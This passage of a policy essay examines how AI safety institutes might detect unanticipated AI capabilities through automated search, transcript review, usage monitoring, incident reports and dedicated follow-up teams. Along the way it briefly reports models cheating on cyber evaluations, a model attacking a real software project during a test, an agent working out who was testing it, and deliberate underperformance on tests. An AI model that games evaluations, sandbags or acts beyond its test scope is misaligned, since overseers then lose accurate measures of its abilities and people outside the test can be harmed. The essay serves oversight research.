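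These results are impressive for the price, but they do not show that the method would catch a dangerous capability nobody had listed. The tasks were short and text-only, so they could not reveal what an agent might do over several days. The scientist also decides what counts as interesting, which is another filter that could remove something unfamiliar. The marking is least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a new ability is most likely to appear. Code-breaking would be an exception, since anyone can check whether a message has been decrypted correctly.

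A fair trial would measure recall, the share of a model's unusual abilities that the search finds. One team could train a model to have several such abilities without telling a second team what they are, and the second team could run the search and count how many it finds. Lu and colleagues did not run a test like this.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a later system that divides its effort between exploring new topics and examining more closely the failures it has already found. It checks each failure against verifiable evidence and groups related ones into patterns, which are easier to act on than separate mistakes. Its developers tested it on five benchmarks. For a safety institute, grouping unexpected successes would be more urgent than grouping failures.

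**Transcript review.** A transcript records the steps a model took during a task, which a score for completing the task leaves out. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A test that checks only the final answer can count a successful cheat as an ordinary success. AISI has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help evaluators examine transcripts.

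Kapoor and colleagues say that transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 10,000 hours, or roughly five working years, to read 200 million tokens. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and it may miss something of interest. If evaluators tell it to look only for cheating and deception, they limit the search to categories they already had in mind. They could also ask it to report whatever it is least able to explain, and have people read a random sample to see what it misses.

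Some capabilities appear only when many people use a model for a long time, so institutes can look for them by studying how people use models. A test that lasts an afternoon could not reveal a user becoming dependent on a chatbot. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents can use to learn what tasks people give to agents. It also plans to track how businesses and individuals use AI, partly to identify new risks. The EU code suggests that companies watch public forums and software repositories, collect feedback from users, and offer anonymous ways to report problems.

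This method can find uses that no tester imagined, but only after people have started using the model. The companies also hold the best data, so an institute that relies on public sources will learn little about what happens in private conversations or inside firms. Fuller access would raise privacy concerns.

**Incident reports.** An incident is the clearest sign that a list is missing a category. In July 2026, an AISI test ended with a model acting against a real software project, behaviour the test may not have been designed to measure. By 28 September, AISI had published results from testing another company's model with a new evaluation of unsanctioned attacks. A behaviour can therefore go from an incident to a standard test in about two months.

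Companies respond to incidents too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising its framework that August, with new monitoring that has a computing overhead of about 20%. The incident and the approach of a powerful hacking model affected the rules more obviously than any published scan did. An incident report comes too late to warn the first victim, but it gives everyone else some warning if the people involved publish it quickly.

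### Whether the history of scanning transfers

The best argument that AI safety institutes can find capabilities nobody anticipated is that they can test a trained model before the public has it. No panel could have examined a transistor in 1937, because nobody had made one. But if a model has already learned to do something new, a tester can discover it by trying the model, without having predicted it. Popper's argument about predicting future knowledge does not apply, because testing an existing model is an experiment.

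Testers can also repeat the experiment thousands of times on identical copies of a model, at little cost. They don't need to know beforehand what they will find, just as a chemist can screen compounds for useful effects without knowing which ones will work. Such a search could in principle find surprises of the third grade, or even the fourth. No past horizon scanning method could run repeated tests like this, so the field's poor record on new categories is not good evidence about what a search of an existing model can find.

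But AI safety institutes have much less time than the roughly six years that the first conservation scan gave its readers. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming Astra model might meet the "critical" threshold for hacking. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that the model did. OpenAI had defined the threshold 16 months earlier, so its staff knew what to test for and what safeguards they would need. With an unlisted capability, they would also have had to notice it, work out how it could cause harm and build a test, perhaps all in a few weeks.

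A developer can lengthen this period by delaying a release, whereas Ogburn's committee had no way to postpone television. Under the EU code, companies agree not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. But these commitments apply to risks that somebody has already identified, and AISI has no regulatory powers. An institute that finds something strange must persuade a company to wait, with little evidence and a launch date approaching.

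Secrecy also limits what outsiders can examine. Companies use their own models before release, so a model with a new ability may be in use inside a company for months before an institute sees it. AISI's partnerships with companies give it better access than the 1937 panel had to military radar, but the companies still largely decide what to share and when. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators access before release, and legal protection for tests that would otherwise break the terms of service. They argue that independent tests often reveal things that company testers miss while focusing on known threat models.

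A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a difficulty with no parallel in the older history. A jet engine, for example, runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an AI agent in a sealed-off environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

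Deliberate underperformance matters most for unlisted capabilities. If a model does suspiciously badly on a standard hacking test, evaluators can compare its score with those of earlier models and investigate, but they have no earlier scores for an ability that nobody expects. AISI is working on ways to detect such underperformance, including methods that examine a model's internal activity. For an open-ended search, these methods would have to work on tasks that nobody chose in advance.

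A model's abilities also depend on the tools and instructions that people give it later. OpenAI treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. This is prudent because, before release, testers can't try every tool that users will connect to the model over the following year.

On balance, the history is a poor guide to how much testers can find in a finished model. It is a much better guide to how people neglect an odd finding that fits no category because a more familiar danger takes up their time. The history also applies fully to models that do not exist yet. Institutes have to hire staff and build tests for next year's models now, but they can't test those models yet, just as the 1937 panel couldn't examine a transistor because it hadn't been invented.

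### Four responses and what they cost

An institute could add hundreds of capabilities to its list, including those that only one expert suggested. Building full threat models for all of them would be far too expensive, but quick checks can be cheap. The automated system, for example, wrote tasks for about 10 cents each. Suppose an institute runs 1,000 quick checks on every model, and 1% wrongly indicate a dangerous ability. Staff would have about ten false alarms to investigate. At two days each, that is 20 working days per model, or one full-time job if a new model arrives every month.

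That is not much, and one of the 1,000 checks could easily have been "find a weakness in this cipher". The list would mainly catch surprises of the second grade, which have been the most common misses so far. It would also give staff a reason to feel safe about everything that passed, so an institute should publish the list and record what it left out.

An institute could organise tests around what a model achieves rather than how it achieves it. For example, a category for gaining access to protected information would cover hacking a server, breaking a cipher and talking an employee into revealing a password. AISI currently splits some of these between its cyber misuse and human influence teams. Its work on self-copying models already starts from a function and breaks it into smaller abilities, so the approach is practical.

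However, broad functions are hard to test, and it is easy to claim afterwards that they covered a new capability. A category such as "cause harm at scale" would fit nearly anything and help nobody prepare. Each function needs several concrete tests that cover different routes to it, and at least one test should not specify the route. Some functions will still be missing, because nobody can describe them until another technology exists.

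An institute could give a small team the job of following up results that fit no listed domain. The team would read odd transcripts, talk to people who use the models, and order new tests without first having to prove that a finding is dangerous. This would directly address the lack of follow-up, which is where most unlisted capabilities are lost. It is also the obvious remedy for a regulator that has assigned nobody to scanning.

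If an institute with 40 researchers reserves 10% of their time for this search, it loses the equivalent of four people's work, which might otherwise have produced four new evaluations a year for dangers it knows are serious. In most years the team may find nothing important, so managers will be tempted to move its staff to the next urgent launch. OpenAI promised such a workstream early on, which is a reason to ask any institute for evidence that the work continues. The team should keep a dated record of everything it considered, including what it rejected, so that outsiders can later measure how often it was right.

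This looks like the most valuable option an institute can carry out by itself, provided that it comes with a long list of quick checks. A search that produces thousands of results is little use if nobody has time to examine the strange ones. Nobody has published a comparison of institutes with and without such a team, so the argument for having one is based on how earlier warnings were lost.

Governments can also prepare for damage without knowing what will cause it. Hospitals can practise working without computers, software companies can learn to fix flaws faster, and public laboratories can keep spare capacity. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI spreads through fields more slowly than its abilities grow, and argue that early evidence of a new ability gives institutions more time to build resilience.

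Of the four responses, only resilience could help with a category nobody manages to name. It is also the most expensive, and most of the work falls to organisations that a safety institute does not control. No form of resilience protects against every harm. Backups help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, for example, but do nothing for a patient who has become dependent on a chatbot. Slow adoption may not delay harm much either, because an attacker can use a new hacking ability without waiting for any institution to change.

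Searching and resilience work best together, because even a short warning is useful to an organisation that can act on it. When Kapoor and colleagues' agent got its app into the App Store, they told Apple four weeks before telling the public, so that the company could prepare for many automated submissions.
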